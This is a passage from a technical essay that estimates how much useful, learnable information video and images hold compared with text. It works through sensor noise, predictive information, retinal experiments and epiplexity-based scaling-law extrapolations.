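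To avoid storing similar frames in full, the program searches an earlier frame for a block that resembles the current one. It stores how far the block has moved and, where the match is poor, a correction. This reduces the stream to 8 megabits per second, the rate of a high-quality YouTube video, which also has to cover scenes with movement and cuts. Earlier frames reduce the stream by a factor of about 8 once the noise has been removed, but with the noise still present, even perfect knowledge of a motionless scene reduced it by a factor of only 1.2.

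Comparisons with text therefore depend heavily on whether the video compression is lossless or lossy. The lossless stream for the motionless scene would reach LeCun's 90 terabytes in three weeks, while the YouTube stream would take nearly three years.

### What the remaining bits are made of

Pinkard and his co-authors estimate how much information a camera's image holds about the objects in front of it. They fit a model to the recorded images to estimate their total entropy, then subtract the entropy of the noise. The difference is the mutual information between the recording and the image that a noiseless camera would have produced. With the figures from the table, 7.8 bits minus 6.3 leaves about 1.5 bits per pixel of information about the scene, so four-fifths of the lossless file would be noise. This share is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different pictures and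 noise depends on the camera and the light. The share would be higher in dim light. Doubling the noise adds almost one bit to every colour value, or nearly 180 megabits per second, while the recording holds less information about the scene.

More pixels do not always help. Pinkard and colleagues calculated how well a camera could distinguish one point of light from two fainter points close together. A sharp but noisy image sometimes carried less information for telling these apart than a blurrier image with less noise.

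Other evidence suggests that much of the fine gradation in a pixel is noise. Petrov and Zhaoping (2003), in *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, varied the number of grey levels in their pictures and measured how much information nearby pixels shared. The shared information stopped growing at about 6 bits per pixel, or 64 grey levels. A real surface usually covers several pixels, so if finer levels showed more of it, the shared information should have kept growing.

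The amount of noise can determine the result of an entropy estimate. Theis and his colleagues tested their model on artificial pictures of overlapping shapes, in which neighbouring pixels can have exactly the same value. Such a pixel can be predicted from its neighbour with unlimited precision, so the pictures' redundancy would have been infinite if the researchers had not added a little noise. A similar problem arises with real photographs when a model treats brightness as continuous. *Inference and Mixture Modeling with the Elliptical Gamma Distribution* (2014) reports that even a small amount of extra noise can change a model's score substantially.

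Noise has a pattern that a model can learn, but the pattern takes little information to describe. After enough noisy frames, the model has learned how large the errors usually are and how they depend on brightness. Further frames keep adding millions of unpredictable bits per second, but the model learns almost nothing more about the noise from them.

Exact texture is different because it is part of the scene. A model can learn what gravel looks like, how light falls on it and how it gives way underfoot, but it cannot predict the position and shade of every stone on a path it has not seen. A lossless file has to record them all. Another path of the same gravel would require just as many bits, but the model would learn much less from it.

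Premkumar (2025), in *On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models*, studied how image models divide their capacity between small-scale detail and the content of a picture. In models that generate images pixel by pixel, a large share of the stored information went into small-scale detail, because matching neighbouring pixels precisely takes a lot of information. The connection between a picture and its label, such as "dog", depended almost entirely on larger features. Premkumar also let a model build its own summary of each picture and controlled when during generation the model could use it. When the model could use the summary only while filling in textures, the summary contained little or nothing about the type of object.

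At 2.91 bits per value, a 64-by-64 colour picture takes about 35,800 bits, while naming one of 1,000 categories takes at most 10. A robot that has to pick up a cup also needs its shape, position and orientation, but even a few hundred bits for each of several objects would be a small part of the 35,800.

How much people say about a picture is just as poorly related to how much visual detail it has. Greene and Trivedi scored photographs on visual complexity, based on their edges, colours and variety of line directions. They also scored the photographs on the length and variety of written descriptions from more than a thousand people. Across 120 photographs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.03, practically zero. The descriptions also helped predict how people would misremember a picture's borders, while visual complexity did not. Both scores are rough, and neither is in bits.

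Fine detail can still matter. A hairline crack in a pipe or the small print on a medicine bottle may occupy only a few dozen pixels, and lossy compression can erase it. A robot may need to see a floor's texture to judge whether it is slippery. Which details matter depends on the task, but a bit of small print and a bit of sensor noise add equally to entropy. An engineer can therefore use an estimate of 7.8 bits per pixel to work out how much storage is enough for an exact copy, but not how many of those bits would help a model do anything besides reproduce the image.

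## How much the past of a scene tells about its future

Sensor noise can take up most of a lossless video file, but it does not help predict the next frame. Predictive information, the number of bits that a signal's past provides about its future, is a better measure of useful information because it leaves out such noise. For any source whose statistics stay the same, predictive information grows more slowly than the length of the recording, so its share of the total information shrinks towards zero as the recording gets longer.

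### Why most of a recording cancels out

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning* (2001), start from the entropy S(T) of a window of length T, which is the average number of bits it takes to specify everything in the window. If a past of length T and a future of length T′ were unrelated, specifying both would take S(T) + S(T′) bits. In reality it takes S(T + T′), and the difference is the predictive information:

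I(T, T′) = S(T) + S(T′) − S(T + T′)

This is ordinary mutual information, with the past and the future in place of two coin flips.

The sticky coin repeats its previous result nine times in ten. The first flip takes 1 bit to specify and each later one takes 0.47, so N flips take 0.53 + 0.47N bits. Ten past flips take 5.22 bits, twenty future flips take 9.91, and all thirty together take 14.60. The predictive information is 5.22 + 9.91 − 14.60 = 0.53 bits. A past of a million flips would give the same result, because earlier flips add nothing once the last one is known.

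The 0.47 bits per flip cancelled because thirty flips contribute equally to the sum whether they come as one window or two. The same thing happens with any steady source. Its entropy has a part proportional to time and a remainder:

S(T) = S₀T + S₁(T)

The proportional parts cancel, since S₀T + S₀T′ − S₀(T + T′) = 0, and only the remainders are left. As the future becomes infinitely long, the predictive information approaches S₁(T). S₀ is the rate at which the source produces details that nobody could predict from the past, such as camera noise or the exact pattern of gravel on a path that the camera never revisits.

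S₁(T) must grow more slowly than T, because S₀T already includes all the growth that is proportional to time. The ratio of S₁(T) to S(T) therefore tends to zero as T grows. Bialek and his co-authors call this a law of diminishing returns, and it holds even for an observer with an infinite future in which to use the knowledge.

### Three kinds of growth

The amount of information the past holds about the future can keep growing even as it becomes a smaller share of the total. Bialek and colleagues simulated three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins influenced each other with a fixed strength. In the second, the researchers drew a new strength at random every 400,000 spins. In the third, they also let distant spins influence each other, and redrew all the strengths at the same interval. Entropy rose almost linearly with length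 in all three chains. Once the researchers subtracted the linear part, the remainder was constant for the first chain, grew as the logarithm of the length for the second, and grew as a power of the length for the third.

Predictive information stays bounded when the source has a short memory, like the sticky coin, or repeats a fixed pattern. A pattern that repeats every eight steps provides 3 bits, however long the recording, because an observer who knows the current position in the cycle (one of eight) knows everything that will follow.

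Logarithmic growth comes from a source with a fixed number of unknown quantities, which the observer can estimate ever more precisely. With K unknowns and N observations, the leading term is

I ≈ (K/2) × log₂ N bits

A coin of unknown bias has K = 1. After N tosses, the observed share of heads typically misses the true probability by about 1/√N, so an observer can distinguish about √N possible biases. Identifying one of them takes log₂ √N = ½ log₂ N bits, or 9.97 bits for a million tosses. The exact number depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and is about 9.4 bits if they considered every bias equally likely.

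| Tosses | Bits in the record, at most | Bits about the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 10 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 15 |
| 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 |

After the first million tosses, the next one adds less than a millionth of a bit about the bias.

Real scenes have many more unknowns. Suppose a world has a billion of them and every frame of video gives some evidence about each one, which is a generous assumption. A trillion frames, or about a thousand years of footage, would provide 20 bits about each unknown, or 2.5 gigabytes in total. The footage would take up 33 petabytes at 8 megabits per second, the bitrate of a good YouTube stream. Filming for ten times as long would add 300 petabytes of footage but only 0.2 gigabytes of predictive information.

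Power-law growth is much faster. It occurs when the number of unknowns isn't fixed, because a longer recording lets the observer make out finer details. Bialek and colleagues analyzed the case of an observer who estimates how often each value of a quantity such as wave height occurs, and assumes only that the frequencies vary smoothly. A few samples support a coarse bar chart, and more samples support narrower bars. The number of useful bars and the predictive information both grow as the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data provides ten times as much predictive information. In a simple version of their formula, where the range of values is as wide as the smoothness scale, a million samples provide about 720 bits, compared with ten for the coin.

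Smoothness matters here because it limits how complicated the answer can be. If the frequencies could jump arbitrarily from one height to the next, the samples at one height would reveal nothing about the others. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) states that with infinitely many unknowns, predictive information may vanish or grow more slowly than a logarithm. This appears to conflict with Bialek and colleagues, but they agree that predictive information vanishes without any constraint. They show that a suitable constraint, such as smoothness, produces a power law.

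### Which kind of growth video might have

Bialek and his co-authors conjecture that the predictive information in the data reaching our senses grows without limit. Their best evidence comes from text. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg reanalysed Shannon's letter-guessing data and found a component of the entropy that grew roughly as the square root of the text's length. Shannon had thought readers gained little from seeing more than about 100 characters of context. Scheibner (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, replaced the human guessers with language models and found that in many texts the next character kept getting easier to predict as the context grew to at least 10,000 characters.

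Neither result proves that text follows a power law indefinitely, because a source with a huge but fixed number of unknowns can be hard to distinguish from one with infinitely many. The loss curves of trained models also provide evidence, but they have the same limitation.

The difference may not matter much to a learner with limited experience. Bialek and colleagues estimate that 10 square millimetres of the brain area for recognising objects contain about 5 billion synapses, the adjustable connections between nerve cells. Someone who moves their eyes three times per second sees only about a billion views in ten years of waking life. They argue that animals with fewer examples than synapses can learn successfully only if they start with sensible assumptions about the world. If so, the amount of footage a learner needs depends partly on those assumptions.

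### The same quantity as excess entropy

Researchers in computational mechanics, which studies how physical systems store and process information, use the name excess entropy for the predictive information between an infinite past and an infinite future. *The Organization of Intrinsic Computation* (Feldman, McTague and Crutchfield, 2008) gives two other ways to calculate it. One is to work out, for each block length, how much an observer who sees only blocks of that length overestimates the randomness of the source, and add up the results. Someone who looks at single flips of the sticky coin estimates 1 bit per flip, which is 0.53 bits too high. Someone who looks at pairs or longer blocks gets the right answer, so the overestimates sum to 0.53 bits. The other way is to plot entropy against block length and extend the straight part of the line back to a block length of zero, where it meets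 the vertical axis at 0.53 bits.

Excess entropy is most useful when predictive information stays bounded, since otherwise excess entropy is infinite. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) notes that a good predictor must capture all of the excess entropy. This may require storing more bits than the excess entropy contains. To predict the sticky coin, an observer must remember the last result, which takes a full bit but provides only 0.53 bits of information about the future.

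Feldman and colleagues also compared excess entropy with randomness in many simple systems, including chaotic equations, magnetic spins and random processes with short memories. They found no general relationship between the two. Two streams that produce the same number of unpredictable bits per second can differ greatly in how much information their pasts hold about their futures. An entropy estimate such as 7.8 bits per pixel therefore can't be converted into predictive information.

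### Measuring prediction in the retina

To measure predictive information directly, a researcher needs to see what follows the same past many times. Palmer, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Predictive information in a sensory population*, did this with very simple films and small groups of nerve cells. They pressed pieces of retina from larval tiger salamanders onto an array of 252 electrodes and projected the films onto them. They identified the signals of 49 ganglion cells in one experiment and 53 in the other. Within a sixtieth of a second, a cell nearly always fired at most once, so a group's response could be written as a short string of ones and zeros.

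In one film, a dark bar moved as if attached to a spring and pushed by random forces. Because the researchers had written the rule for its motion, they could calculate how predictable it was. They made 30 different endings and 100 lead-ins to each. Every lead-in and ending lasted about 0.8 seconds. If the cells responded in a distinctive way just before one particular ending, whatever the lead-in, their response had to contain information about that ending. *Efficient representation as a design principle for neural coding and computation* (2007) describes an earlier version of this design, in which researchers recorded from a fly's neuron while rotating the fly outdoors.

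Some facts about the bar are much more useful for prediction than others. In one of Palmer's calculations, an observer has 0.42 bits of information about the bar's current position and velocity. This information provides 0.40 bits about the bar's position and velocity a sixtieth of a second later if it is mostly about position, but only 0.18 bits if it is mostly about velocity.

One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the film's past. That much information about the past could provide at most 0.097 bits about the future, and the cells provided 98% of that limit, plus or minus 39 percentage points. Each of the 53 cells in the recording belonged to at least one group that came close to the limit. But the researchers could search many groups for each cell, and the error is large. The experiment is good evidence that some combinations of cells select predictive information efficiently,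 but weaker evidence that the retina as a whole does.

The researchers also played a 19-second film of fish feeding among swaying plants in a tank 102 times. Nobody knows the rule for how such a scene changes, so they measured how much information the cells' firing at one moment gave about the same cells' later firing. For groups of nine cells, this averaged well over 1 bit per spike, and some of it lasted for hundreds of milliseconds. The retina's firing was most predictable for this film, the most natural of the scenes, and less predictable for the moving bar. It was least predictable for a randomly flickering checkerboard, where predictability disappeared within a few frames.

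These amounts are tiny. Nine cells together provided less than one bit about their own firing a moment later. The predictive information grew faster than the number of cells, so any estimate for a whole eye would be a guess. The information was also easy to compress. A simulated downstream cell that could only fire or stay silent kept, on average, 82% of the predictive information from four retinal cells.

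More recent work suggests that the eyes of several species favour predictive features. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species* (Taylor, Zenke and colleagues, 2026) compares artificial retinas trained on films of natural scenes. One version learned to reproduce the current frame, and others learned to predict a later one. The predictive versions better matched recordings from macaques, marmosets, mice and salamanders on all five datasets, and the best ones predicted 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead. The researchers suggest that this is about as far ahead as an animal needs to see to catch prey or escape a predator. Their scores measure how well the models fit real cells, not how many predictive bits the films contained.

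### Natural motion, and the missing number for video

The closest measurements for natural scenes are of motion. In *A dynamic scale-mixture model of motion in natural scenes*, Salisbury, Palmer and Rieke (2025) used a fixed camera to film 15 scenes of insects, fish, plants in the wind and flowing water, each for about four and a half minutes. They tracked 8,192 points per scene for about a second each. A point's velocity stayed correlated with its earlier velocity for hundreds of milliseconds. Past velocities explained nearly all the variation in the next frame's velocity, except in three films of insects, where the insects changed course too quickly.

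Speeds also varied much more than they would under a bell curve, with many slow movements and occasional very fast ones. The typical speed rose and fell even within a single second, as animals changed their behaviour or the wind picked up. These changes hardly affected how well past motion predicted the next step, but they did affect how uncertain the prediction was.

Salisbury and colleagues report the share of variation explained, which can be converted to bits. If a quantity follows a bell curve, explaining 99% of its variation provides ½ log₂ 100, or 3.3, bits. A moving point's velocity has a horizontal and a vertical part, so it would provide about 7 bits about its next value. The conversion is rough because real speeds do not follow a bell curve. The estimate also covers only the next sixtieth of a second, and one-second tracks are too short to show longer patterns, such as a fish returning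 to the same corner every evening.

No one appears to have published a direct estimate of the predictive information in natural video. Salisbury and Palmer explain that such an estimate would be hard to obtain, even for a nerve cell's response to a film, because an image sequence of any useful size has far too many possible versions to sample. They recommend measuring something simpler, such as the paths of the main objects. The same problem arose in *Temporal-Spatial Processing of Event Camera Data via Delay-Loop Reservoir Neural Network* (2024), which used clips of hand gestures with 32,768 values per frame. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate mutual information instead, but they applied it to the spatial and temporal content of the clips rather than to their past and future. Morawski and colleagues warn that this type of estimator is unstable on sequences, and they tested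 their own method only on synthetic data.

Video compression gives a crude estimate of predictive information, the information a scene's past holds about its future. Using earlier frames reduces the storage needed per pixel from about 1 bit to 0.13, which saves about 1.8 million bits on a high-definition frame of 2 million pixels. These are file sizes, not entropies, so the true figure could be quite different. Adding up the savings over an hour of footage would also overstate the total, because unchanging parts of the scene, such as a wall, account for much of the saving in every frame, but predictive information counts them only once.

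### Walls count as much as laws

Predictive information counts an unchanging wall only once, but the wall can still add many bits. Suppose a noiseless camera films a randomly chosen scene in which nothing ever moves. If one frame takes H bits to specify, then the past, the future and the two together each take H bits, so the predictive information is H + H − H = H. For a 64-by-64 picture, that could be as much as 35,800 bits, all of which amount to knowing that everything is still where it was. Whether a wine glass breaks when it lands on a tiled floor is a yes-or-no question, so the answer holds at most one bit, but a household robot would need that bit more than the exact pattern of the tiles.

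Bialek and colleagues partly address this by measuring complexity with only the part of the predictive information that grows without limit, which excludes the motionless scene. But remembering walls can also produce unlimited growth. Suppose the camera that moves along a wall of 1,000-bit strips is equally likely to step in either direction, and the wall is endless. In a million steps, the camera visits about 1,600 different strips on average. It will eventually return to all of them, so remembering them provides about 1.6 million bits of information about the future. The number of strips visited grows as the square root of the number of steps, so the predictive information grows as a power law, even though the remembered strips provide no rule that would help predict another wall.

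The theory also assumes a stationary source, whose statistics never change. In the second spin chain, the interaction strength stays the same for only 400,000 spins, so an observer can gather only about nine useful bits about it before it changes. Homes and streets change too, as people move furniture and replace appliances. A robot that gets better at its job changes its own recordings, because it drops fewer cups. Old footage can therefore lose value faster than the formulas suggest. As *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out, nobody has the infinitely long recording that the theory relies on.

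Finally, the measure ignores how much computation a prediction requires. Bialek and colleagues mention that finding the right model may be very hard, and that the effort may increase with the length of the recording, but they set the problem aside. For example, a screen could show static that a secure random-number program generates from a secret 128-bit key. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out the key from a short stretch of static and predict every later frame. The film therefore contains 128 bits of predictive information, but no real model could ever distinguish it from noise.

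## How much structure a limited learner can extract

Predictive information counts every regularity in a recording, including those that no real model could find, such as the pattern in static generated from a secret key. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, counts only the structure that a learner can extract with a given amount of computing. By this measure, text holds much more structure than images or video. In an extrapolation to a trillion tokens of each, it holds about twelve times as much as video. But the video estimate is based on about 100 hours of half-second clips, and counting the parameters of the models used for it differently reduces the ratio to between four and five.

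### A message in two parts

Suppose a sender has to transmit a million flips of the coin that lands heads nine times in ten, using as few bits as possible. The message can consist of a program that assigns probabilities to the flips, followed by the flips in a code based on those probabilities. A program that treats the coin as fair is very short, but the coded flips then take a million bits. Adding the coin's bias to three decimal places makes the program about ten bits longer and shortens the coded flips to 469,000 bits. Giving the bias to twenty decimal places would add more than 50 further bits to the program and save only one or two in the coded flips.

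Finzi and colleagues apply this reasoning to any dataset X, with a limit of T computing steps. They consider every program P that can, within T steps, generate data and calculate the probability of any given data. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the other term is the average number of bits that the data need in its code. The two parts of the shortest message then get separate names:

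S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

S_T is the epiplexity, and H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to a learner with that much time. X is the whole dataset, such as five billion tokens of text, not a single page or picture. For the million coin flips, S_T is about ten bits plus the fixed length of a simple prediction program, and H_T is about 469,000 bits.

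Statisticians have long used two-part messages to choose the best model for a dataset, a method called minimum description length. Finzi and colleagues instead use the length of the best model to judge the dataset. They also add a time limit to handle the screen of static. They prove that, for a learner with a realistic time limit, the time-bounded entropy of such static is almost its full length, while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant.

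The definition also works for a camera filming a randomly chosen, motionless scene. A short program can treat the first frame as random and then repeat it, so the scene's details count as time-bounded entropy. Predictive information, by contrast, included those details in full.

A conditional version, S_T(Y|X), measures the structure a learner needs to predict Y when it already has X. For example, a model that labels photographs has to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, but not how to draw either. For a robot, X could be the camera images and Y the next movement, so the pattern of the carpet would matter only if it affected the movement.

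### Why noise and simple patterns both score low

A longer program is worth sending only if it saves more bits than it adds. For random digits, no program does better than "all ten are equally likely." For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, a program of a few lines already predicts everything. Epiplexity is high only when the data contain many regularities that each save some bits, so that a long program saves more bits than it adds.

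Finzi and colleagues demonstrated this with cellular automata. These are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps from its starting state, so the epiplexity they measured was conditional. Under rule 15, the rows follow a simple repeating pattern. The models learned it almost at once, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low. Under rule 30, the outcome looks random to anyone who cannot run all the steps. The loss never fell, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity almost zero. Under rule 54, small shapes travel along the row and collide in ways that a model can partly learn. The loss fell slowly for a long time, and epiplexity was high.

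All three rules are equally short to write down, but they differ in how much a learner that cannot simply run them has to learn instead. More computation usually reveals more structure, though Finzi and colleagues found an exception. With enough computation, a model of rule 54 learned to work through the steps one after another. It no longer needed what it had learned about shapes and collisions, and its epiplexity suddenly dropped.

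### Measuring structure with a loss curve

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so researchers use neural networks instead. A network's file size is a poor measure of what it has learned, because a network with a billion parameters takes up as much space before training as after. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure the training process.

In the simpler of their two methods, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of data using the network's predictions, which are poor, so the batch takes many bits. Both sides then train their networks on that batch in exactly the same way, and the next batch takes slightly fewer bits. At the end the receiver has all the data and a trained network, although the sender never transmitted a single parameter. The total number of bits is the area under the loss curve. Subtracting what the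 same data would have cost with the finished network leaves an estimate of what the network learned:

structure ≈ Σ (loss on batch i when first seen − loss on batch i with the final network)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over the first billion tokens, then stays there. The area is half of 7 × 1 billion, or 3.5 billion bits. For random tokens, the loss never falls, so the area is zero. For a simple repeating pattern, the loss might fall from 10 bits per token to zero within a million tokens, giving an area of only 5 million bits. To estimate S_T, researchers try many combinations of model size and training length and keep the one that gives the shortest two-part message within the time limit.

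Excess entropy is also a sum of overestimates of randomness, but those overestimates shrink as the observer sees longer blocks. Here they shrink as the network trains, so the result depends on the network as well as the data. The area also includes anything else that lowers the loss. For example, a network trained on footage from one kitchen can memorise details of that kitchen, and the information it memorises is counted as structure.

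Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not rigorous. The total and the amount subtracted may both be too high, so the difference could be wrong in either direction. They also cannot show that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) also call the argument heuristic, because every bit of the message encodes data and none belongs to the model specifically. They prove that a closely related area limits the average description length of the trained model, but only for classifiers that fit their training labels almost perfectly. Video prediction models cannot meet that condition, because unpredictable detail keeps their loss well above zero.

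The other method is rigorous but slower. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) trains a "student" network on its own generated examples, which are selected by a "teacher" network trained on real data. The receiver can generate the same candidates, so the sender only transmits the index of each selected example. When the teacher and student agree, this takes almost no bits. The message therefore grows only when the student has something to learn, and noise in the data does not lengthen it.

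In Finzi's comparison, estimates from the loss curve were typically several times larger than those from this stricter method, though the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order. The stricter estimate can still be too high because it includes information that the student learned early and later forgot. The estimate also depends on the learner. Qiu and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold. An inefficient learner can therefore make a dataset appear to have more structure than it does.

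### Text, chess and small pictures

Finzi and colleagues used the stricter method to compare web text, chess games and small pictures. Their paper gives the size of each dataset as 5 billion tokens in the main text and appendix, but as 1 billion in a chart caption. They trained models of up to 160 million parameters, with a limit of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs (arithmetic operations) for training and for encoding the data.

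Text had the most structure, followed by chess. The pictures had the most total information but the least structure, because over 99% of their information was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. In all three datasets, structure was only a tiny part of the information.

Qiu and colleagues later ran a similar comparison on 5 billion tokens per dataset. Text again had the most structure and pictures the second most, while random strings and simple repeating strings had very little. The two papers share several authors, so their agreement is a useful check on the method but not an independent replication.

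Each picture in the experiment was a greyscale square of 32 by 32 pixels, with one token per pixel. The pictures came from CIFAR-5M, a collection that a generative model made to imitate a standard set of photographs. Five billion tokens covered about 4.9 million pictures. The text was divided into single characters, so 5 billion tokens were only about 5 gigabytes. The experiment is good evidence that a stream with more entropy can have less structure, but pictures this simple are weak evidence about what a model could learn from high-definition film.

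### Extrapolating to a trillion tokens

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used scaling laws that other researchers had already fitted. They took the law for text from Hoffmann and those for images and video from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They assumed a trillion tokens of each kind of data and a compute budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about what Meta used to train Llama 3 70B. Language again had the most structure, and raw-pixel images had the least. Video had less structure than still images of the same resolution, which they think is probably because successive frames repeat so much.

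With unlimited computing, the penalty for a small model disappears from the scaling law. After training on u tokens, a model's loss is then higher than its minimum by (u/D₀)^(−β). Adding up the area above the final loss for a dataset of D tokens gives

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

in nats. A small β or a large D₀ means that the loss falls slowly, so the model is still learning late in training and the area is large.

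The sums that follow are not results from the paper. They put its published constants into this formula. For text, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion tokens, so a trillion tokens give

0.399 × 411 × 3.80 × 10⁸ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰ nats ≈ 9.0 × 10¹⁰ bits

For video, β is 0.718 and D₀ is 179 million tokens:

2.546 × 842,000 × 2,421 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁹ nats ≈ 7.5 × 10⁹ bits

A trillion text tokens therefore hold about 11 gigabytes of structure, roughly twelve times the 0.9 gigabytes in a trillion video tokens. These figures assume unlimited computing. With the actual budget of 10²⁵ FLOPs, the gap is about elevenfold. Structure makes up about 3% of the information in the text and less than half a percent of the information in the video.

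The gap widens as the datasets grow. Doubling the data multiplies the structure by 2^(1−β), which adds 64% for text but only 22% for video. To match a trillion tokens of text, video would need 12^(1/0.282), or about 6,700, times as many tokens. The table repeats the calculation for the pictures in Henighan's study. Some are raw pixels. A tokenizer first turned the others into grids of codes, with each code representing a small patch.

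| A trillion tokens of | Structure, in billions of bits | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 | 64% |
| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, 1,024 codes each | 13.9 | 36% |
| Pictures, 64 × 64 pixels, 256 codes each | 13.7 | 47% |
| Video, 64 × 64 pixels, 256 codes per frame | 7.5 | 22% |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 raw pixels | 5.0 | 52% |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 raw pixels | 3.1 | 13% |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 raw pixels | 1.3 | 35% |

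For any β between 0 and 1, structure grows more slowly than the data. Ten times as much text provides 5.2 times as much structure, and ten times as much video only 1.9 times as much. Bialek and his colleagues described the same power-law pattern for predictive information.

The two quantities still differ, because predictive information depends on how much predictions improve as the observer sees more of the same recording, while the formula depends on how much a model improves with more training. Henighan and colleagues found that their video models' loss on each successive frame of a clip followed a power law plus a constant, as it did for successive words in text. If the loss above that constant falls more slowly than one over the number of frames, predictive information in video has no upper limit. But the clips had only 16 frames, too few to tell whether the pattern continues.

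### How much weight the video figure can bear

Henighan's team used about 700,000 clips from the web, totaling 100 hours. They shrank each frame to 64 by 64 pixels and encoded it as 256 tokens. Each 16-frame clip lasted about half a second, long enough to show a cup falling off a table but not what happened before or after. The whole dataset came to about 2.9 billion tokens, so reaching a trillion requires extrapolating about 350-fold. Hoffmann's team fitted their text law to runs that used up to 500 billion tokens, so reaching a trillion for text requires extrapolating only twofold.

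Nor did Henighan and colleagues measure how the loss on video falls with more data. They measured how it falls with more computing, and how the best model size grows with computing. Finzi's team derived β from those two results:

β = 0.14 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

where 0.14 is the exponent for the loss and 0.71 the exponent for the model size. The value they used, 0.718, includes a correction. Henighan's team had left out the embedding tables, the parameters that represent individual tokens and their positions. In a large model these hardly matter. But by the formula that Finzi and colleagues use, they add about 130,000 parameters to a video model that has only 10,000 others.

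Without the correction, a trillion video tokens would hold about 20 billion bits of structure instead of 7.5 billion. Doubling the data would add 43% instead of 22%, and video would need fewer than 20 times as many tokens to match text, instead of 6,700 times. The correction is reasonable, because embedding tables are part of the model. But results that change this much with the correction depend heavily on the smallest models in the study, and Henighan and colleagues report that their smallest video models did not follow the trend. Text ranks above video with or without the correction, but the estimate of how much more video it would take to match text depends heavily on it.

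The results for pictures give another reason to doubt the exponents. Henighan's team used the same web photographs at every resolution, but β is 0.57 at 8 by 8 pixels, 0.82 at 16 by 16 and 0.40 at 32 by 32. It is hard to see why the speed of learning should rise and then fall as pictures get sharper. Errors in the fits are a more likely explanation, and the value for video comes from the same kind of fit.

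Tokenization also changes how much structure a model can extract. Finzi and colleagues point out that encoding pictures as patches greatly increases their structure, and suggest that this lets the model concentrate on their content. The tokenizer does remove a lot of detail. In Henighan's fits, a 32-by-32 picture in raw pixels has 6,806 nats of unpredictable information, while a 64-by-64 picture in 256 codes has only 1,047, despite having four times as many pixels.

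But part of the increase comes from comparing equal numbers of tokens. A raw 32-by-32 picture takes 3,072 tokens, one for each colour value, so a trillion tokens cover 12 times as many pictures when each takes only 256. For equal numbers of pictures, the formula gives 5.0 billion bits of structure with raw pixels, compared with only 3.4 billion with 256 codes and 8.6 billion with 1,024 codes.

The comparison between text and video likewise depends on whether it is made per token or per hour. At Henighan's rate of about 8,000 tokens per second, a trillion tokens are only 35,000 hours of video. By LeCun's estimate of reading speed, a person would need about 50 million hours to read a trillion tokens of text. Fifty million hours of video would come to 1,400 trillion tokens and hold about 58 billion bits of structure, almost two-thirds as much as the text. That figure is only an illustration,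 because it extrapolates the fit to about 500,000 times the data behind it.

The pessimistic estimate of how much video it would take to match text, 6,700 trillion tokens, is about 235 million hours at this rate. People upload that much to YouTube in roughly ten months, so the amount of footage is less of an obstacle than the cost of training on it, at least for clips of this size.

### Whether the structure is useful

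Epiplexity measures how much a model learns, regardless of what it learns about. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task. They expect it to help on average, because a model that has learned many regularities is more likely to have some it can reuse.

In their clearest test, they trained one group of models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and another group on the same games with the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the data in that order had higher epiplexity. They then trained both groups briefly on two new tasks. The groups did about equally well on chess puzzles, but the models that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, a task further from the original training.

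In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) call the link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks "largely untested" and try to test it on text. They trained a separate model with 124 million parameters on each of five kinds of text, including Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers. Models trained on text with higher epiplexity tended to score better on seven standard tests (correlation 0.88). With only five models, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in twenty.

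Su and colleagues also used epiplexity during training to choose which kinds of text to give a model more of. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on ten tests from 42.2% to 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method. For smaller models, the advantage over the earlier method was only 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. These gains are real but small, and they provide little evidence about whether structure from video helps a model with anything other than video.

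A few bits of structure can also be disproportionately important. Henighan and colleagues took models that had learned to predict 32-by-32-pixel pictures and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Larger models kept improving at a steady rate on this task, even at sizes where their predictions of the pictures had almost stopped improving. They suggest that important information about a picture's content may lie in the "last few bits" of the loss. The area under a loss curve weights all bits equally, so a measure dominated by early, easy gains could miss much of what makes video worth training on.

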